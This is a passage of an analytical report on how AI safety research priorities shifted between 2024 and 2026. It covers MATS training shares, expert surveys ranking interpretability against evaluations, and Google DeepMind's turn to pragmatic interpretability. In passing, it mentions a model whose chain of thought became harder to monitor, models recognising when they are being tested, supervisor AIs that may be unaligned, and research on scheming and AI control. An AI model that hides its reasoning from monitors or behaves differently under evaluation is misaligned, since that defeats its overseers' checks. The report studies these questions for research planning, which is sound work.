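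Whole organisations have moved too. Redwood Research had already partly left interpretability when Segerie wrote in 2023. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* classed all ten Redwood researchers under AI control, and in January 2026 Kidd listed Redwood's team among MATS's oversight and control mentors. Redwood made this change without replacing its researchers, which suggests that at least some interpretability staff can retrain within a few years.

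Labeling researchers by their organization can make them appear to have changed fields when they haven't. Lee Sharkey was the first author of Apollo Research's review of open problems, and by January 2026 Kidd counted him among the people at Goodfire. McAleese labels Apollo as evaluations and Goodfire as interpretability, so his method would record the loss of one evaluations researcher and the gain of one interpretability researcher, although Sharkey worked on interpretability at both.

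### Whether governance recruits the same people

Governance probably loses fewer people to interpretability than evaluations do. It has its own fellowships, including the Horizon Fellowship and those run by the Centre for the Governance of AI and RAND, and Kidd says some of them are older than MATS. Governance's share of MATS has stayed at about a tenth for two years. Kidd attributes this partly to these other programmes and partly to the committee that advises on mentors, which has tended to rate governance researchers lower.

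The skills also differ more. In the 2025 interviews, employers complained that many technically strong candidates do not know how government institutions work, and said that people learn most of this by working in them. The gap may not take long to close, since Barnes reports that one to three years of policy experience is plenty to start making an impact. But an interpretability researcher who moved into policy would spend part of that time learning what a law graduate may already know.

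Technical governance is the exception. In summer 2025, one scholar designed a way to verify what a datacentre is computing without exposing private data. This work requires engineering expertise more than legal expertise, and interpretability could easily attract the same person.

In summer 2026, 1,683 MATS applicants expressed interest in empirical research, 445 in policy and strategy, and 373 in technical governance. Applicants chose about 1.6 subjects each on average, but these totals are consistent with almost any amount of overlap between empirical research and policy. In autumn 2025, over 30 of SPAR's more than 80 projects were in policy, a substantially larger share than before, so newcomers who want to try governance have more opportunities than the MATS figures alone suggest.

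### How much displacement there is

About 63 per cent of MATS scholars in winter 2023–24 might not have done alignment research without the programme, which suggests that it brings new people into the field. At least 83 per cent of its interpretability applicants in summer 2026 also applied to evaluations, which suggests that interpretability draws researchers away from other safety work. Both can be true of the same person, who might have stayed at a software company if MATS had not existed, but worked on evaluations if MATS had existed without offering interpretability.

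A philanthropist deciding whether to fund another interpretability programme should give most weight to the first figure, because her money may bring in people nobody else would have recruited. The organisers of a programme with a fixed number of places to divide should give more weight to the second.

A programme evidently does not need to give interpretability half its places to fill the rest. At MATS, interpretability's share of the programme fell from about half in winter 2023–24 to about a quarter in 2026, while applications rose from 429 to 2,203. Interest in AI safety grew for other reasons in those years, and the application process changed, so nobody can say how many more people would have applied if interpretability had kept its share.

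Later jobs could show whether people stay in the research area they trained in. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a 2024 survey of 72 former scholars, found that 49 per cent were working on alignment or control at an organisation and 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. MATS surveyed 123 in the third quarter of 2025 and again found that most respondents worked at safety organisations or leading AI companies. Successful alumni are more likely to answer such surveys, and neither result separates people who trained in interpretability from the rest.

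MATS could measure displacement more directly with records it already has. Its mentors rank the applicants they want, so it could identify applicants whom both an interpretability mentor and an evaluations mentor wanted. It could then check which mentor each one joined and ask them a few years later what they were working on.

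## How researchers' stated priorities moved from 2024 to 2026

Interpretability's share of the MATS programme fell from about half to about a quarter between early 2024 and 2026. Over the same period, several prominent researchers gave up hope of fully understanding large models, but few of them called for less interpretability funding, and some called for the field to include more kinds of work.

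### What the surveys asked

*Big Picture AI Safety*, which the research nonprofit FAR.AI published in May 2024, summarises interviews held with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked which research direction or other activity would most reduce existential risk, and how. (Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential.) Six people favoured mechanistic interpretability, the most popular answer, and two spoke against it. Four favoured black-box evaluations, which judge a model only by its behaviour, and four favoured governance work.

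Supporters of interpretability had different reasons. Neel Nanda called it "big if true". Evan Hubinger of Anthropic found it hard to imagine succeeding without interpretability, because he saw no other way to rule out deception completely. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wanted more work on black-box evaluations relative to interpretability. Cotra thought evaluations could provide up to 85 per cent of what people need. She thought interpretability might provide all of it after some breakthroughs, but doubted there was time for them.

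A lead of two votes among 17 people means little. The interviewer chose people partly for their seniority and accessibility, and found nobody available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a historically influential group with distinctive views. The interviewer also counted only what people brought up, so some who didn't name interpretability may have liked it too.

In the same month, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reported the views of about 125 alignment researchers. Most did not think current research was on track to solve alignment, or that it covered the plausible approaches well. These answers concern the portfolio as a whole, so a funder can't infer from them which part should grow.

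The most detailed ranking comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. Each person rated only areas they knew, by agreeing or disagreeing with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5:

- Importance: solving the area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of damage.
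- Tractability: another $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to get a "promise" score out of 25. They then ranked the 76 areas with at least three ratings for each statement. Different kinds of interpretability came out far apart:

| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
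| Evaluating deception, scheming and related behaviour | 3 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Mechanistic understanding and limits of language models' reasoning | 12 | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.50 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 |
| Changing pretraining to make models more interpretable | 27 | 4.00 | 3.80 | 15.20 |
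| Debate | 32 | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 |
| Developmental interpretability (how structure forms during training) | 50 | 3.75 | 3.29 | 12.32 |
| Interpretability foundations | 55 | 3.38 | 3.43 | 11.57 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 |

The people who rated these areas already preferred applying interpretability to analyzing features and circuits nine months before Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction. Applying interpretability was also among the five areas with the least disagreement, while feature and circuit analysis had the second most.

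The average for circuit analysis doesn't show how much the seven people who rated its importance disagreed. Only two sets of ratings fit the published average and variance: 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1 or 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1. So four or five people thought it important, two or three did not, and nobody was neutral. With so few people, one opinion can change the ranking a lot. If someone who rated its importance 1 had rated it 5, circuit analysis would have risen from 60th to 49th.

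The survey's tractability statement comes close to asking about marginal value because it concerns the next $10 million, but the scores measure how strongly people agree, not how much good the money would do. Someone could strongly agree that two areas are important while thinking one is ten times as important as the other. The two-year limit also counts against slow research, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. They put deeper understanding of models among the areas that probably need larger programmes over several years. For the next two years, they recommend funding independent tests of dangerous capabilities, tools for scalable oversight, and testbeds for systems of many agents.

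Interpretability came first in FAR.AI's survey and no higher than 12th in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, but this doesn't show a trend or a change of mind, because the surveys asked different questions of different groups. FAR.AI's interviewer asked for the best way to reduce existential risk, accepted governance as an answer, and counted mechanistic interpretability as one direction. O'Brien and colleagues asked about much smaller disasters, deliberately left out governance, and split interpretability into several areas. About half of their respondents who gave their background were academics, whereas everyone FAR.AI interviewed took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously.

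### Who changed their mind

Researchers who stated their views more than once give better evidence of change. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie attacked almost every argument for interpretability in a 2023 essay. When he later reviewed the essay, he said some of its claims were now incorrect. He now thought interpretability was more feasible, mainly because of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and representation engineering, although he still saw big problems with SAEs. He stood by what he had written about the community's priorities.

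These views are consistent. If Segerie doubled the weight he gave interpretability, say, from 1 to 2, and kept governance at 6, he would still want three times as much spent on governance. One of his reasons for optimism weakened in March 2025, when Google DeepMind researchers reported that SAEs had performed worse than simple probes and made SAE research a lower priority.

A month later, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "doubling down on interpretability" and had a detection goal for 2027. He thought the field was "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way", especially because of recent work on circuits. He pointed out that a year earlier, researchers could not trace a model's thoughts or identify millions of concepts inside it.

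Two leading companies had reached very different conclusions within weeks. Google DeepMind had asked whether one tool beat simpler ones at a specific job, while Amodei emphasised how much more researchers could now see inside a model. Both could be right, since researchers may learn a lot about a model before they can do much with that knowledge.

Nanda's change of view is the easiest to follow. In the FAR.AI interviews, he described mechanistic interpretability as a speculative bet with a large payoff. By July 2025, according to Wiblin, he had moved from expecting a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". He thought the most ambitious vision of interpretability was probably dead, because competition would push companies to deploy human-level AI before researchers could overcome the obstacles. He still wanted to make interpretability as good as possible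 at finding deception, as one safeguard among several.

Nanda gave an example of how easily researchers can overestimate their understanding. One group edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When someone asked how to get to the tower, the model gave train directions to Rome, as if the researchers had replaced one fact with another. But later work showed that if someone mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could also answer Rome. The edit had apparently overridden the old fact without removing it. Nanda still considered the original study valuable, but he warned that an edit like this could leave dangerous knowledge in a model that its developers believed they had made safe.

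### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in early December 2025 that it was turning to pragmatic interpretability. It had already cut back its research on SAEs, and it now gave up near-complete reverse-engineering as its guiding aim. The team conceded that this was giving up "in a strictly technical sense", but thought its real goal, making advanced AI go well, did not require complete understanding.

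The team kept much of its earlier work. It still uses models' internals, explores unexpected behaviour for limited periods, and develops new methods when standard ones fail at an important task. It would welcome even a very complex method from ambitious reverse-engineering if someone could show that it worked. In a talk that week, Nanda said the team now chooses projects by starting with everything that might help, then keeping only what seems essential to making advanced AI go well, suits interpretability researchers, and can be tested on today's models.

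The team asked other interpretability researchers to choose their next project in much the same way, and to spend a few days on prompting, steering and probes before trying anything complicated. It wanted reverse-engineering to be one approach among many, but it did not ask funders to spend less on interpretability as a whole.

The change was less sudden than the announcement suggested. In the 2023 discussion of Segerie's essay, a Google DeepMind researcher, stressing that this was a personal view, had already described the company's interpretability work as mainly a way to give other alignment techniques something new to build on. In its announcement, the team said that Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at the company, had been right about many of its points well before the team was.

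A few days after the announcement, Shah told Wiblin that his team knew what it needed to do and mostly lacked people who could build it into Gemini without breaking something else. He named Redwood Research's work on AI control as probably the most useful outside research, and expected arguments based on control to be the company's main case for Gemini's safety in the medium term. If he had to change careers, he said, finding ways to speed up governance would be one of his top two choices. He expected AI to accelerate technical safety research about as much as capabilities research, but doubted that governance would keep up.

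This gives interpretability a modest place in the portfolio of a company that employs one of the best-known interpretability teams. But Shah also thought the safety community overemphasised one of the main alternatives, evaluating models before release, although he wanted developers to check each new version for harmful tendencies.

Shah's outlook depended partly on his median estimate that monitoring a model's chain of thought would keep working for another four or five years. Nine months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than its predecessor's. That makes Shah's forecast look optimistic, though one model doesn't refute it.

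### The debate in 2026

The demand for practical results spread beyond Google DeepMind. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a position paper from May 2026, proposes judging interpretability by what people can do with its findings. For policy, the test is whether regulators and safety teams can use a method, for example in an audit, rather than how much insight it gives "a handful of researchers staring at neuron visualizations". The paper argues that interpretability already passes in many cases, but acknowledges that many lines of research lack evidence of practical benefits, which has made other machine-learning researchers distrust the field. Its proposed remedy, similar to the Google DeepMind team's, is to compare each method with alternatives that don't use interpretability.

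The field did not unite behind this approach. Leo Gao had defended ambitious reverse-engineering in late 2025, and David Bau had defended curiosity. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still found different priorities among researchers who study models' mechanisms for safety, and declined to recommend a single approach. They named better evaluation methods and safety benchmarks as the most pressing open problems in interpretability. Funders can pay for work on these problems without settling the argument over aims, since both ambitious and pragmatic researchers need to know whether their explanations are right.

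Doubts about the alternatives also grew more specific. In August 2026, Bengio and colleagues pointed out a basic gap in scalable oversight, which is that when one AI system supervises another, nobody has verified that the supervisor is aligned. This gap becomes more serious as AI companies use more AI in their own research, including for safety oversight. Bengio and colleagues also warned that oversight methods could help developers build systems too capable for people to monitor. These problems could increase demand for evidence from inside the supervising model, though better behavioural tests might meet some of that demand.

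### Less hope, less money and a wider definition

"Researchers have become more sceptical of interpretability" could mean that they have less hope of fully understanding a model, that they want less money to go to the field, or that they now use the word for other work. The main participants differ on each of these:

| Person or organisation | Hope for deep understanding | Money and people | Scope of the work |
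|---|---|---|---|
| Segerie, after his review | More than before | Still puts other work first | – |
| Anthropic, April 2025 | High, because of recent results | More | – |
| Nanda, July 2025 | Much less than before | Field too popular relative to other alignment work, but still needs people | Any method that helps |
| Google DeepMind's team, December 2025 | Much less than before | More for pragmatic work | Wider |
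| Hendrycks, 2025 | Low for years | Less for mechanistic research | Prefers representation engineering |
| Gao, late 2025 | Enough to justify a big bet | Continue the ambitious work | – |

Interpretability may deserve as much funding as before even if researchers no longer expect to understand models fully. Suppose a funder first gives it a 5 per cent chance of doing 100 units of good, then revises this to a 50 per cent chance of doing 10. The expected value is 5 units both times. The funder should now support different projects, because long attempts to explain a whole model look much less promising and tools that work fairly well look somewhat more so. Whether total funding should change depends on how the earlier and later estimates compare, and Nanda's phrases don't include numbers for either.

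A wider definition of interpretability can hide a loss of support for the original work in surveys, as it can in headcounts. Suppose that in 2024, 40 of 100 researchers want to prioritise reverse-engineering, which is what they all mean by "interpretability". Two years later, only 20 still do, but another 25 want to prioritise probes and steering, which they also call interpretability. A survey that asked only about "interpretability" would report a rise from 40 to 45 per cent. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues avoids this problem by asking about narrower areas.

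### What people said and what they paid for

Research training shifted away from interpretability before the best-known public statements did. MATS had reduced interpretability's share and chosen its summer 2025 mentors before Nanda's July interview and months before his team's announcement. Its 2026 figures give no sign that the announcement led to a further cut.

Open Philanthropy was putting large sums into evaluations while interpretability was still popular among FAR.AI's interviewees. O'Brien and colleagues report that it gave $25 million in grants for benchmarks that test AI agents on realistic tasks, more than half the $40 million in its 2025 call for all technical safety research. The comparison doesn't show that it valued evaluations more, because realistic benchmarks may cost more to build, and some measure how capable agents are rather than how safe. In April 2025, Open Philanthropy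 also asked for proposals to improve capability evaluations.

People outside Anthropic can't easily check whether the company expanded its interpretability work. McAleese's headcount doesn't separate Anthropic's interpretability staff from the rest or show how their number changed. Arb Research's 2025 review lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic. At least two of them, Chris Olah's Interpretability team and Jack Lindsey's Model Psychiatry team, studied what goes on inside its models. Lindsey's team steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests. The list doesn't show the teams' budgets or whether they had grown.

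Shah said in December 2025 that Google DeepMind was hiring fewer safety researchers than Anthropic or OpenAI, but he was talking about his department in general. OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire in 2026 suggests more willingness to pay for interpretability than any of these statements do. However, OpenAI's recent security breaches may have changed its priorities more than researchers' debate did.

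### Who speaks, and why

Hendrycks thanked Nanda for announcing his team's change of direction because "most people pivot quietly". If he is right, public statements leave out most changes of mind, and the unannounced ones may differ from those people announce. Suppose ten researchers lose faith in reverse-engineering and ten others gain it. If five of the first group write about their change of mind but only one of the second does, readers will mostly see researchers losing faith, even though overall opinion hasn't moved.

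Organisations also have self-interested reasons to publish their priorities. Amodei's essay advertises jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team and the commercial promise of its research. He may well believe all of it, but he would have had reason to sound confident even if he didn't. Google DeepMind's team denied that it was trying to prove itself useful to Google, and said the company gave it a lot of autonomy. Outsiders can't check either claim. The team's admission that it made "significant tactical errors" with SAEs is more credible than those claims or its praise for its new approach, because the admission reflects badly on a year of its own work.

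Surveys have a similar problem. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written papers on the areas being rated, and because the answers were anonymous, they could not check whether respondents favoured their own research. If respondents did, the scores for interpretability are probably too high, which makes it more striking that people who knew circuit analysis well enough to rate it placed it so low. But the same bias would raise the scores for evaluations, so it doesn't explain the gap between evaluations and interpretability.

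Some researchers dislike setting priorities at all. A few of FAR.AI's interviewees said that people in AI safety spend too much time thinking about how their work will have an impact, and Richard Ngo made a similar complaint about Google DeepMind's announcement. People who think this way are more likely to do ambitious basic science and less likely to write about how much of it the field should fund.
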